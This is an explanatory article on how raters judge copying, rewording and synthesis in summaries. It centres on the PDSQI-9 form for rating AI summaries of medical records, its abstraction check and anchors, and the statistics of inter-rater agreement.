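# Grading synthesis and copying in summaries: how evaluators judge abstraction and why they disagree

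## What a grader decides about copying, rewording and synthesis

Text summarization turns one or more texts into a shorter one that keeps the most important content. Researchers have built programs to do this since the 1950s, and large language models now write summaries of news articles, meetings and medical records. To grade a summary, a person (called a rater) or another program usually receives the summary, the text it came from (the source) and a set of written rules, and returns a score.

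Part of grading a summary is deciding whether it copies a sentence from the source, rewords it, or combines several facts into a conclusion that doesn't appear there. Graders can't judge such a conclusion just by comparing the two texts, and two careful graders can disagree about it.

### Extractive and abstractive summaries

An extractive summary copies words, phrases or sentences from the source, while an abstractive summary uses new wording. *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization* (Zhang, Yu and Zhang, 2024) illustrates both with a news story about Nik Wallenda, a high-wire performer who planned to walk on top of a turning observation wheel in Florida. The extractive summary copies three whole sentences. The abstractive one combines the date, the height of the wheel and Wallenda's earlier walks from different parts of the article in new sentences, but it contains no new conclusion,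 and a reader could trace every clause back to the article.

The word "abstractive" therefore covers two activities. Rewording changes the expression but not the content, while synthesis combines several source facts into a statement that none of them makes alone. A summary can reword without synthesizing, though the border between the two is not always sharp. In *TalkLess* (2025), a paper on a method for shortening recorded speech, the sentences "The meeting started at 9 AM" and "The budget was over by 20%" become "The 9 AM meeting revealed a 20% budget overrun." This is nearly all rewording. The only addition is "revealed", which implies that the overrun came to light at the meeting, and most raters would probably accept it.

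Merging sentences is a separate skill from drawing a conclusion. *Analyzing Sentence Fusion in Abstractive Summarization* (2019) distinguishes compression, which shortens a single sentence, from fusion, which combines two or more sentences into one. Compression is easier, because a writer can often cut a clause and leave the rest grammatical and true. Cheung and Penn (2013), in *Towards Robust Abstractive Multi-Document Summarization*, treat synthesis as a further step, in which the writer makes a more general statement that is directly useful to the reader, such as describing a series of related events as a trend.

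Cheung and Penn also compared human news summaries with those of mostly extractive programs. They broke sentences into pairs of a verb and a role, such as "kill" and its object, and counted how many source sentences were needed to supply the pairs in each summary sentence. The average was 1.58 for people and 1.06 for the programs. They could not rebuild the human summaries from the source articles alone, but could once they added other articles on the same kind of event. That fits with people using knowledge of how such events usually go, though a matching verb in another article is only indirect evidence of what a writer knew.

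### Three rules for condensing a text

An older account of summarizing separates rewording from synthesis more clearly. In *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production*, Kintsch and van Dijk (1978) treated a text as a list of propositions, or single statements, and proposed three rules a reader uses to reduce the list to its gist.

- Deletion drops a proposition that the reader does not need in order to interpret a later one. In "Anna took a red bus to the clinic and saw a doctor there", the colour of the bus can go. The clinic has to stay as long as "there" does.
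- Generalization replaces several propositions with one that names the class they belong to. An example from Brown and Day (1983), in *Macrorules for Summarizing Texts*, is a list of cats, dogs, goldfish, gerbils and parrots that becomes "pets". Kintsch and van Dijk specify the "immediate superset", the next class up, so "living things" would go too far.
- Construction replaces several propositions with a larger fact of which they are the normal conditions, components or consequences. John left the house, went to the station and bought a ticket; the summary has him going to London. Brown and Day file this case under "integration", but it fits the 1978 construction rule.

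Construction comes closest to synthesis, and it depends on the reader knowing about the world, for example that buying a ticket is a normal part of a train journey. In the formal theory, the result must follow from the propositions it replaces. The London example does not quite meet that standard, because John could have bought his ticket and missed the train. Kintsch and van Dijk allowed for this, noting that actual readers also infer the gist from incomplete information. They listed rewording (changes of vocabulary and order) separately from the three rules, as "optional transformations", and left it out when they applied the model.

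Construction also seems to be the hardest rule to apply. Brown and Day asked schoolchildren and college students to summarize two short texts on deserts and noise. Every age group left out trivial and repeated material about 90% of the time or more. The researchers had removed the topic sentence from some paragraphs so that a good summarizer would need to invent one, which they regarded as roughly equivalent to construction. Tenth graders invented a topic sentence in about a third of the places that needed one, and college students in only half.

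### The diabetes example

The Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument (PDSQI-9) is a nine-item form for rating AI summaries of medical records. Its rubric appears in *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), by a team from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and partner institutions. One item starts with an abstraction check, in which the grader decides whether the source called for abstraction. The rubric describes abstraction as "paraphrasing and synthesizing", but its worked example is clearly a synthesis.

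The example lists three facts about a patient: an HbA1c of 9.2%, a prescription for metformin, and the patient's report of not following dietary recommendations. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two to three months, and metformin lowers blood sugar. The rubric's model summary replaces this list with "poorly controlled diabetes due to suboptimal adherence to treatment and lifestyle changes".

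| Words in the synthesis | Basis in the three facts | What the writer added |
|---|---|---|
| "diabetes" | The test result and the prescription | Recognition of the disease they point to |
| "poorly controlled" | HbA1c of 9.2% | Knowledge of what counts as good control |
| "due to" | None | A cause |
| "suboptimal adherence to treatment" | A metformin prescription | The assumption that the patient did not take it properly |
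| "lifestyle changes" | Dietary recommendations not followed | A step from diet to lifestyle in general |

Some of these additions are riskier than others. A physician knows that 9.2% is high and would hardly consider "poorly controlled" an inference. But the rubric gives no target value, so a rater without medical training could not confirm the phrase from the three facts.

Naming the cause requires a larger inference. Diet affects blood sugar, so the explanation is a reasonable guess, but the dose could also be too low or the disease could have advanced. Nothing in the facts indicates that the patient missed any metformin tablets. The order of events is also unclear. If the doctor prescribed the drug in response to the 9.2% result, failure to take it cannot explain that result. The sentence is easier to defend if "treatment" includes the diet. But a clinician in a hurry may well read it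 as a remark about the pills, and talk to the patient about taking them when the real question is whether to change the dose.

A more cautious synthesis would be that the diabetes is poorly controlled and the patient reports not following the recommended diet. This keeps the judgement about control without attributing it to diet. Whether it is the better summary depends on how much a rater values a complete explanation over a safe one.

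### Grading a copied sentence

A copied sentence is easier to grade than a reworded or synthesized one because the rater can check whether it appears in the source. The standard is faithfulness, meaning how well the source supports the summary, not truth. Under the PDSQI-9 rubric, repeating a clinician's mistaken statement does not count as fabrication.

After the look-up, the grader still has to decide whether the sentence was worth including and whether it misleads out of context. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, had annotators examine 1,600 summaries that 16 extractive systems had made from 100 news articles. The annotators found at least one of five problems in 484 of them, or 30.3%. This is good evidence against Zhang, Yu and Zhang's claim that extractive summaries are "inherently faithful".

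One example comes from an article on an Indian army team that planned to clear rubbish from Mount Everest. The summary joins the fragments "More than 200 climbers have died" and "to clean up the trash". Both are in the article, but the climbers died trying to reach the summit. Most of the problems were less serious. The most common, in 15.4% of summaries, was a word such as "he" or "that" with no clear referent, which may confuse a reader without leading to a false belief. Another 4.9% were misleading in some other way, such as by implying that the wrong contestants had won an eating contest. A rater therefore has to find the copied sentence in the article and read the passage around it.

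### Grading a synthesis

A rater can't check a synthesis against a single source sentence. The rater still has to find the facts behind it and decide whether it belongs in the summary, and then make several other judgments.

- Does the conclusion follow? The rater has to choose how strong the support must be, since few useful conclusions follow with certainty. Causes are especially awkward. In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), a paper on automatic judging of summaries, inferring a cause that the source does not state appears in a list of things that can make a summary's accuracy impossible to settle.
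- What outside knowledge may the writer use? A strict rater accepts only what the source contains and strikes out "poorly controlled". A physician will usually allow common medical knowledge. Cheung and Penn's results suggest that the strict rule would count against many human summaries too.
- Did this reader need it? A diabetes specialist who sees 9.2% gains little from being told that control is poor. A surgeon planning an operation may gain more.
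- Is the level of generality right? "A chronic illness" would be true of the patient and nearly useless. "Lifestyle changes" is broader than the diet in the notes, and a rater could find it helpfully general or needlessly vague. The "immediate superset" rule helps with a list of pets, but there is no obvious next class up from a test result, a prescription and a diet.
- Did the writer miss a better one? Here the rater is grading something that is not on the page. The PDSQI-9 rubric illustrates extraction with a patient who has shortness of breath, a raised white blood cell count and a shadow in one lung on an X-ray. A summary that copies all three is faithful, yet together they suggest pneumonia, and a physician might mark the missing diagnosis as a fault.

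Brown and Day avoided that last difficulty by writing their own texts, so they knew in advance where a topic sentence was missing. A rater reading real medical notes doesn't have that information, and has to work out what a good synthesis would have been before noticing that the summary lacks one.

Two raters can agree on the facts in the source and still give different scores. One may mark the diabetes sentence down for its claim about treatment, while the other reads "treatment" broadly and rewards the sentence for giving a complete explanation. Both may also give a middling score for different reasons, which the score alone does not show. One may think the cause lacks support, and the other that the wording is too general.

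### What the summary is for

The answers to several of these questions depend on who will use the summary. Sparck Jones (1998) wrote in *Automatic summarising*, "It is impossible to evaluate summaries properly without knowing what they are for." She divided purpose into the situation in which people will use the summary, the audience, and the use. A summary may help someone find a document, preview it, remember it, or do without it.

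Sparck Jones's main example is a service that sends public librarians summaries of book reviews to help them decide what to buy. The librarians may not have the full review, so the summary has to replace it and convey the reviewer's attitude to the book. A proper test would be whether librarians buy the same books after reading the summaries as they would after reading the full reviews. She accepted that this would take a large study and that book prices, among other things, would complicate it. She still thought such tests were better than comparing a summary with its source, which she considered useful only as a rough check. One of her reasons directly concerns synthesis, since a summary may properly contain information that was not in the source if the reader needs it.

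In the PDSQI-9 study, raters took the position of a clinician seeing the patient at a first office visit. The cause of the poor control matters a great deal to that clinician because it affects what to do next, and stating a wrong cause does more harm than stating none. A dietitian would care mainly about the report on diet. A researcher collecting HbA1c values would want the 9.2% copied exactly and would not need the synthesis.

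Kintsch and van Dijk had reached a similar view from the psychology of reading. In their model, the reader's goals determine which propositions are relevant. Someone who reads the *Decameron* for its plots will come away with a different gist from someone interested in the role of women in fourteenth-century Italy. Kintsch and van Dijk thought that when the goals are vague and the text has no conventional form, the gist would be "haphazard" and no theory could account for it. Similarly, if nobody tells raters who a summary is for, each will presumably imagine a reader, and some of their disagreement will come from having different readers in mind.

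### Measuring agreement between raters

To measure how consistent raters are, researchers have several of them score the same summaries and then calculate an agreement coefficient. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters gave the same answer.

Suppose two raters judge, for each of ten summaries, whether the source called for a synthesis. If they both answer yes for four, both answer no for four, and split on two, their agreement is 80%. If they both answer yes for eight and split on the other two, each answering no once, their agreement is still 80%, but it is much less meaningful, because raters who each answer yes nine times out of ten would agree about 82% of the time if they answered at random in those proportions. That figure is the sum of 0.9 × 0.9 for a double yes and 0.1 × 0.1 for a double no.

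Chance-corrected agreement takes this into account:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

This measure, Cohen's kappa, is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. The first pair of raters would agree 50% of the time by chance, so they score (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. The second pair score (0.80 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), which is about −0.11. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance but uses disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for more than two raters, and on a five-point scale it can count 1 versus 5 as a larger disagreement than 4 versus 5.

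In the study by Zhang, Wan and Bansal, two annotators judged whether each of the 1,600 extractive summaries was misleading in some way that the other four categories did not cover. At least one annotator answered yes for 149 summaries, and both did for 79. They therefore agreed on about 96% of the summaries, but in nearly all of those cases neither had answered yes. Correcting for chance lowers the agreement to about 0.67. The annotators agreed on just over half of the summaries that either of them found misleading. Even that probably overstates their agreement, because each had rechecked the summaries that only the other had flagged.

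For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which compares how much scores vary between summaries with how much they vary because the raters differ. If nearly all the variation comes from the summaries, the ICC is close to 1. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* uses ICC(3,k), one of several forms, which has two features that tend to raise the value.

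This kind of ICC ignores a steady difference in severity. If one rater gives four summaries 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a more lenient rater gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, their percentage agreement is zero but their ICC is 1, because the gaps between summaries are identical. It also describes the average of a group of raters (the k in the name is their number). If a single rater's scores have an ICC of 0.50, the average of five such raters has an ICC of about 0.83, because their individual quirks partly cancel out. The 0.50 still applies if a hospital has only one physician check each summary.

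## A rating form that first asks whether abstraction was needed

Only some medical records contain facts that belong together, and most rating forms leave raters to decide how this should affect the score. With the PDSQI-9, the rater first decides whether the notes called for any abstraction, and scores the synthesis only if they did. The form is based on an older one that lacked this question.

### From the PDQI-9 to the PDSQI-9

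The older form is the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), which is used to judge physicians' notes in electronic records. Stetson and colleagues tested it on admission notes, progress notes and discharge summaries in *Assessing Electronic Note Quality Using the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9)* (2012). Seven program directors and assistant directors rated the notes, as did 24 attending physicians and chief residents. The form's nine attributes cover a note's content (accurate, thorough, useful, up-to-date), its presentation (organized, succinct, comprehensible) and its reasoning (synthesized, internally consistent). Raters compare the note with a short description of an ideal one and score each attribute from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), according to *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, a study of notes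 in the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

In the PDQI-9, rating a note as "synthesized" is a judgement about its writer. *Impact of a Digital Scribe System on Clinical Documentation Time and Quality* defines a synthesized note as one that shows its author understands how the patient is doing and can plan the care. This definition suits a physician who has just examined someone and has to decide what to do. It is much less suitable for a program that summarizes earlier visits, because the program does not examine the patient and usually has no plan to make. A rater can also judge the program's understanding only from the sentences it produced.

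Stetson and colleagues also concluded that the PDQI-9 needed companion tools to measure redundancy, a familiar problem because physicians paste text from one note into the next. So the form did not settle how to treat copying either.

Peter Stetson later joined the team that adapted the form for AI summaries. A panel of nine revised the items over three rounds, using what the team calls a "semi-Delphi" process. In a Delphi process, experts comment on a draft and the organizers revise it, repeating this until the experts largely agree. Lammert (2025), in *CU Researcher Introducing a New Standard for Evaluating AI in Clinical Summarization*, describes a panel of clinicians, data scientists and technologists, and says the team tried to write questions that left little room for different readings.

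The panel dropped two of the nine attributes, "up-to-date" and "internally consistent". It added "cited", for references to the source notes, and "stigmatizing", a yes-or-no item about language. Raters score the other eight from 1 to 5. For accuracy and synthesis, the rubric has a separate description, or anchor, for each of the five scores, whereas the PDQI-9 had one description of an ideal note.

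The team posted *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* as a preprint in January 2025, and the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* (JAMIA) published it later that year. The main results are the same in both. For the test of whether the form separates good summaries from bad ones, the p-value is below 0.001 in the preprint and 0.002 in a library's copy of the journal abstract. A more important difference is that, of the two abstracts, only JAMIA's mentions that the raters received standardized training. This matters because the wording of the synthesis item leaves a good deal to interpretation. The wording discussed below comes from the preprint's appendix.

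With the abstraction check, raters score synthesis only when the notes call for it. Without the check, a plain, accurate list could lose points because the patient's problems were unrelated. The check also lets raters judge abstraction separately from the accuracy of copied facts.

A more general argument also supports the two-step format. In *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models*, a review by several members of the team, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) note that yes-or-no questions break a complex evaluation into simpler and possibly more objective decisions. Scales with several levels capture more detail but leave more room for disagreement. Item 8 of the PDSQI-9 follows a yes-or-no question with a five-point scale.

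The PDSQI-9 has not replaced the older PDQI-9. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, a 2025 pilot, used a modified PDSQI-9. But CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* recommends the PDQI-9 for collecting human feedback on AI discharge summaries. A 2026 study by Ashok Reddy and colleagues, reported by HealthDay, used a modified PDQI-9 to compare notes from 11 AI tools with notes from 18 people.

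### How a rater works through the two items

Item 2 covers the accuracy of extraction, and item 8 covers abstraction. The anchors, in paraphrase, are as follows.

| Score | Item 2: accuracy of extraction | Item 8: synthesis, if the notes called for abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Several major errors, with invented or falsified information | Wrong reasoning, or wrong connections between facts |
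| 2 | One major error of this kind | Unneeded abstraction, or a grouping that is accurate but inappropriate |
| 3 | A statement from the notes in the wrong context, or a diagnosis or treatment with the wrong specificity | Separate facts with no connection drawn, although the writer could have drawn one |
| 4 | A statement with the wrong source or timing, but correct medical content | Facts in themed groups, without reasoning that reaches a diagnosis or treatment |
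| 5 | Only statements that the rater can trace back to the notes | Reasoning that goes beyond groups of facts to an integrated overview with clear priorities |

For item 2, the rater checks each statement in the summary against the notes for content, context and timing. A single bad statement lowers the score, no matter how many good ones there are.

For item 8, the rater first answers yes or no to whether abstraction was needed. If the answer is no, the rater records "not applicable" and moves on. If it is yes, the rater picks one of the five anchors.

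The diabetes notes from the rubric's own example show how this works. Here are three invented summaries of them:

- A list: "HbA1c 9.2%. Metformin prescribed. Patient reports not following dietary recommendations."
- A sound synthesis: "Diabetes is poorly controlled (HbA1c 9.2%, metformin prescribed). The patient reports not following the recommended diet, which may be contributing."
- An overreaching synthesis: "Diabetes is poorly controlled because the patient has stopped taking metformin."

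| Summary | Accuracy | Synthesis after "yes, needed" | Synthesis after "no, not needed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | 5 | 3 | Not applicable |
| Sound synthesis | 5 | 5 | Not applicable |
| Overreaching synthesis | 2 | 1 | Not applicable |

The list is easy to score because every statement is in the notes and the writer didn't connect three facts that plainly bear on each other. The sound synthesis names the problem, gives the evidence and offers the diet as a possible cause. A demanding rater might give it a 4 for synthesis because it sets no priorities for the visit. The overreaching summary includes an invented fact, that the patient stopped the tablets, and uses it as an explanation, so it loses points on both items for a single mistake.

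The rubric's example sentence, which gives "suboptimal adherence to treatment and lifestyle changes" as the cause, falls between the sound synthesis and the overreaching one. It was presumably meant to score well, but a physician who takes "treatment" to mean the metformin could call the reasoning wrong and give it a 1. That could produce what the team, according to Lammert, treated as a breakdown in consensus, a 1 and a 5 on the same summary, whereas they accepted a difference between 4 and 5.

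The last column of the table is more worrying. If the rater sees no need for abstraction, all three summaries receive the same entry on item 8, including the one with the false explanation. The rater still records the invented fact under item 2, but the error doesn't appear in the synthesis results, where someone would look to find out how well a program reasons.

### A penalty that raters may be unable to give

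Anchor 2 penalizes unneeded abstraction, but raters reach the anchors only after answering that abstraction was needed. If they follow the instructions literally, they can never apply that part of the penalty.

Suppose the notes record a penicillin allergy, a knee replacement in 2019 and a recent flu vaccination, and a summary describes "a patient with orthopedic and immunological history". The phrase is accurate in a way, but it is worse than the three facts it replaces because it hides the allergy from a reader who needs to know about it. A rater who thinks the facts should have stayed separate will answer "no" to the abstraction check, so the summary will not get the 2 that seems to have been intended for this kind of error. To give it that score, the rater would have to answer "yes" against their own judgement.

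The best defence of anchor 2 is that the need for abstraction can vary within a summary. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the PDSQI-9 study, used summaries that each covered three to five earlier visits. A patient might have diabetes notes that need synthesis and an allergy that doesn't. The rater could then answer "yes" because of the diabetes and give a 2 because the writer also put the allergy into a vague category. On this reading, anchor 2 works as intended for mixed records. The other half of the anchor, about groupings that are accurate but inappropriate, is not a problem on either reading.

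This defence still doesn't cover the clearest case, where nothing in the record needed synthesis and the summary synthesized anyway. Other items may partly reflect the problem, since a rater could mark the summary down as less useful, or as less thorough if the allergy has disappeared. But the penalties would then be spread across several scores, and nobody reading the synthesis score would notice that the program habitually abstracts when it doesn't need to.

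Having the rater answer two questions instead of one would fix this: whether the notes called for synthesis, and whether the summary contains any. The rater would choose "not applicable" only when both answers are no. If the notes didn't call for synthesis but the summary contains some anyway, the rater would give it a 2 on the scale, or a 1 if the reasoning is also wrong. This would separate summaries that sensibly left unrelated facts alone from those that connected them, which now receive the same entry.

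The abstraction check also complicates comparisons between raters. If one physician gives a summary 5 for synthesis and another records "not applicable", they disagree about whether abstraction was needed at all. But this disagreement doesn't appear as a difference in scores, as it would if the second physician had given the summary 1. Anyone who reports agreement on synthesis therefore needs to report agreement on the check as well.

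### A missed synthesis scores above an unneeded one

A summary that lists facts it could have connected scores 3, and one that connects facts unnecessarily scores 2. This order may look odd, because a missed synthesis can deprive the reader of the record's most important conclusion, while a needless one may only add clutter.

The argument for asking first whether abstraction was needed is that an unsuitable grouping can do more harm than a plain list. A clinician given a list of accurate facts can still make the connection, but an unsuitable grouping steers the clinician toward one and may leave out the details needed to question it. In the allergy example, the harm comes from the missing word "penicillin". A request for a summary also makes it tempting to tie everything together, so it seems reasonable to discourage that.

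The argument is weaker when the missed conclusion is urgent. The rubric's example of extraction lists three findings that suggest pneumonia but doesn't name it. Most physicians would make the connection at once if the findings appeared together, but might not if they were scattered over two pages. Yet anchor 3 doesn't distinguish between missing a likely pneumonia and missing a convenient heading for two old injuries.

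The scale also combines two different qualities. From 3 to 5, the score rises with the amount of synthesis. Scores of 1 and 2 are for synthesis that is wrong or out of place. The order of the anchors seems cautious, but averages taken from them can reward risk. Suppose a program can either list the facts and score 3, or attempt a synthesis that scores 5 when it works and 1 when the reasoning is wrong. If it works with probability *p*, the average score is

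5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*

This is higher than 3 whenever *p* is above one half. A program whose conclusions were wrong 40% of the time would average 3.4 for synthesis and score higher than one that gave physicians only accurate lists.

Item 2 offsets part of this. If a failed synthesis also contains an invented fact, as in the metformin example, it scores 2 for accuracy and 1 for synthesis, a total of 3. The list scores 5 and 3, a total of 8, and a successful synthesis scores 10. Attempting synthesis now scores higher on average than the list only when 10*p* + 3(1 − *p*) > 8, or when *p* is above 5/7, about 71%. That is still a poor success rate for conclusions about patients. The calculation also assumes that the two scores are added with equal weight. A hospital comparing programs would do better to look at how often each one scores 1 than at the average.

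Raters also may not always follow the order of the anchors. Croxford and colleagues give an example from a test in which language models used the form. One model gave a summary a 2 for synthesis, matching the physicians' median score, because the summary contained "several independent assertions that are loosely grouped" and no integrated understanding. By the anchors, independent statements should earn a 3 and themed groups a 4, so the model seems to have treated the item as an ordinary scale from little synthesis to a lot. The physicians may have had a better reason, such as groupings that didn't suit the emergency physician the summary was meant for, which would justify a 2 under the second half of the anchor.

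### Need and opportunity

The form's first question is whether abstraction was needed, but the preprint's results section reports opportunities for abstraction, and anchor 3 is about a missed opportunity. An opportunity exists whenever two facts in the notes could sensibly be combined, while abstraction is needed only if the reader would be worse off without the combination.

A summary for a diabetes specialist could condense the three diabetes facts into "poorly controlled", but it hardly needs to. A rater who looks for a need might answer "no" and record "not applicable", while one who looks for an opportunity will answer "yes" and give the list a 3. They differ even though both have read the notes correctly and agree about the patient.

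The wider standard would produce more "yes" answers, and probably more 3s, because many summaries leave out a connection they could have made. It would also make the share of "yes" answers hard to interpret. If 70% of summaries passed the check, that could mean physicians needed a synthesis in 70% of cases, or only that one was possible.

The team's own raters may have seen little difference between an opportunity for abstraction and a need for it. The reader they had in mind was a clinician at an office visit, who might not call a pointless combination an opportunity. The training mentioned in the JAMIA abstract could also have settled the question. A hospital that downloads the form doesn't automatically get that training or the same idea of the reader. It would need to tell its raters who the reader is and define need in a sentence, for instance that without the synthesis a physician would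 probably act differently or take noticeably longer to decide. According to the review by Croxford and colleagues, a rater's own beliefs about the task generally shape the assessment more when the instructions are less specific.

### Tracing every statement and going beyond the facts

A summary earns a 5 for accuracy only if the rater can trace every statement back to the notes. To earn a 5 for synthesis, it has to reason about the facts, not just group them. A strict rater could conclude that no summary deserves both. For example, neither "poorly controlled" nor the suggestion that diet may be contributing appears in the three diabetes facts.

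The form's defenders can point out that item 2 is about extraction, so the rater uses it to check the facts that the summary takes from the notes. The 9.2% has to be right, the prescription has to exist and the patient has to have said what the summary reports. The rater uses item 8 to judge whether these facts justify the conclusion. This division is sensible, and it lets a hospital distinguish a program that misreads records from one that reads them correctly and reasons badly.

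"Trace" can also have a looser meaning. A physician can trace "poorly controlled" to the test result in one short step, even though the words are different. The "cited" item helps here because if the synthesis cites the notes with the test result and the diet report, the rater can find the evidence and see how far the conclusion goes beyond it.

Facts and conclusions are hard to rate separately because they often share a sentence. "Poorly controlled because the patient has stopped taking metformin" contains an alleged event and an explanation, and the rater must decide whether to penalize it once or twice. Milder cases are harder to score. "Suboptimal adherence to treatment" might be an acceptable inference, a diagnosis of the wrong specificity (3 for accuracy) or an invention (2). None of the accuracy anchors describes a reasonable inference that goes slightly too far.

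Grading is further complicated because real records include clinicians' own conclusions. If an earlier note says "poorly controlled diabetes, likely diet-related", a program can copy that phrase and satisfy the strictest test of traceability. The summary then contains a synthesis that the program didn't make. This should matter a great deal to someone testing whether the program can reason, though probably not to a physician using the summary. The anchors don't specify whether a rater should give credit for a copied conclusion.

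### Other ways to handle synthesis

The simplest alternative is to score synthesis every time, as users of the PDQI-9 often do. *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* describes nine items with a total between 9 and 45. *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* uses an adapted form in the same way, with nine physicians scoring each item and the scores added up. Every summary gets the same number of scores, so totals are easy to compare, and evaluators can't mark synthesis "not applicable" when a summary abstracts needlessly.

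The problem appears when there was nothing to synthesize. For the record with the allergy, the knee and the vaccination, one rater may give a plain list a 1 for synthesis because it contains none. Another may give it a 5 because leaving the facts apart was the right choice. That disagreement alone changes the total by four points on a scale with a range of 36. Adding a sixth anchor, or extending the top anchor to summaries that rightly contain no synthesis, would reduce the problem. But a 5 would then sometimes reflect excellent reasoning and sometimes none, so a hospital could no longer use the average to learn how well a program reasons.

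Another option is to drop the item. *Impact of a Digital Scribe System on Clinical Documentation Time and Quality* left out the PDQI-9's synthesis question when students rated summaries of recorded consultations, because they could not answer it in that setup. Dropping the item is honest when raters lack the information or training to judge. It also saves time and removes a likely source of disagreement. But then a program that copies all the right sentences and one that explains what they mean can both get full marks. The "useful" item might register some of the difference, though the Veterans Affairs study left it out because its wording was ambiguous. If a form drops every item that requires judgement, it measures only the parts of a summary that are easiest to check.

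The most demanding approach is to have experts list the warranted inferences before anyone sees a summary. Two or more physicians would read the notes and write down which conclusions a good summary should contain, which it may contain and which the notes do not support. For the diabetes record, the list might require "poorly controlled", allow "diet may be contributing" and exclude any claim that the patient stopped metformin. Raters would then check each summary against the list, which would help them notice a missing synthesis. Brown and Day achieved something close to this by removing topic sentences from their own texts. The Croxford review describes a similar method in the Revised-IDEA tool, a form for judging how well physicians document their reasoning, where three of the four items rely on counting.

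Counting is also more informative than a single score. If the experts list four warranted conclusions and a summary draws three, two of which are on the list, then the summary has found half of the warranted conclusions, and two thirds of its own conclusions are warranted. These fractions would distinguish a program that draws few conclusions from one that draws many unwarranted ones, whereas the two could have similar averages on the PDSQI-9.

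Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* that the PDQI-9 was not designed to check for specific components of a note and depends on subjective ratings. Prepared lists would address that complaint. Several of these researchers work for Suki, which sells AI note-taking software. According to Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows*, Suki researchers argue more broadly that the PDQI-9 is poorly suited to such tools. The company has an interest in how its products are graded, but the point about subjectivity is sound.

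The main drawback of a list is the work it takes. Physicians in the PDSQI-9 study already needed about ten minutes per evaluation, and one in five patients admitted to hospital arrives with a record about as long as *Moby Dick*. The experts may also disagree, before any rating begins, about what belongs on the list. If they miss a good inference that a program then finds, a rater following the list would count it as an error unless the rules allowed additions. A surgeon and a diabetes specialist might also need different lists for the same notes.

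The effort could still be worthwhile for a hospital choosing between several programs, because it can test them all with the same records and lists. A clinic that wants to check a few new summaries each week can't reuse records and lists in this way. It would probably do better with item 8, a clear definition of need, and a rule that a rater may record "not applicable" only if the summary contains no synthesis.

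## How far physicians agree when they rate synthesis

In the developers' tests of the PDSQI-9, physicians agreed less about synthesis than about almost any other quality of a summary. They were also rarely unanimous about whether the notes called for abstraction. Several other clinical studies provide less evidence about the problem because they left synthesis out or changed the item.

### The validation study

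*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* used the records of 200 patients from UW Health, which runs hospitals and clinics in Wisconsin and Illinois. Each patient had three to five earlier visits, and the notes typically came to about 3,000 words. Three language models condensed the notes into summaries of a few hundred words. GPT-4o wrote 100 of the summaries, and two smaller models, Mixtral 8x7b and Llama 3-8b, wrote 50 each.

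The developers wanted summaries that ranged from good to bad, so they wrote two kinds of instructions. "Rules" described good practice on particular items on the form, while "Anti-Rules" told the model to make mistakes, such as inventing facts or leaving some out. GPT-4o received a random selection of both, and the smaller models received only Anti-Rules.

Five junior physicians did most of the rating, and two senior physicians with at least ten years' experience rated some of the same summaries. All seven attended a live training session with three example cases. They could raise questions and disagreements during the practice days that followed, and then scored three more cases independently. The developers confirmed that the physicians agreed before letting them rate the full set. Any disagreement in the results is therefore among physicians who had trained together.

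According to the abstract, the seven physicians "evaluated 779 summaries". There was only one summary for each of 200 patients, so 779 must be the number of completed evaluations, or about four per summary if the physicians evaluated all 200.

The developers found no significant difference between junior and senior physicians on 48 summaries, and took this as a sign that the form is reliable. But the test detects only a consistent difference between the two groups. If the senior physicians score one summary two points higher than the juniors and the next one two points lower, the differences cancel out, even though the groups disagree about both summaries.

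### Agreement on each item

The table lists the eight items that raters score from 1 to 5, in order of agreement. The last column gives the published ICC converted to the value for a single rater.

| Item | Median score (middle half of scores) | ICC, average of five raters | Krippendorff's alpha | ICC, one rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited | 4 (1–5) | 0.947 | 0.765 | 0.78 |
| Succinct | 4 (3–5) | 0.911 | 0.663 | 0.67 |
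| Thorough | 4 (2–5) | 0.793 | 0.421 | 0.43 |
| Organized | 3 (2–4) | 0.792 | 0.400 | 0.43 |
| Accurate | 5 (4–5) | 0.791 | 0.394 | 0.43 |
| Useful | 3 (3–4) | 0.751 | 0.348 | 0.38 |
| Synthesized | 3 (3–4) | 0.611 | 0.308 | 0.24 |
| Comprehensible | 5 (4–5) | 0.500 | 0.146 | 0.17 |

Synthesis ranks second to last on every measure of agreement. Its alpha of 0.308 means the physicians disagreed about 69% as much as they would have by chance. The figure for citations is about 24%, which is unsurprising because a rater can see at once whether a summary has any citations and then look them up.

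The published ICCs look much better than the alphas because they describe the average of five physicians' scores. To find the value for one physician, divide the published ICC as follows, where *k* is the number of raters:

ICC for one rater = ICC*k* ÷ (*k* − (*k* − 1) × ICC*k*)

For synthesis this is 0.611 ÷ (5 − 4 × 0.611), or about 0.24. So about a quarter of the variation in one physician's synthesis scores comes from differences between summaries that the other physicians would also see. The rest comes from the physician's own view of each summary, or from chance.

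For seven of the eight items, the converted ICC is higher than alpha by no more than 0.04. This is expected because alpha counts it as disagreement when one physician consistently rates more harshly than another, and this ICC does not. The small gap suggests that no physician was much harsher than the rest.

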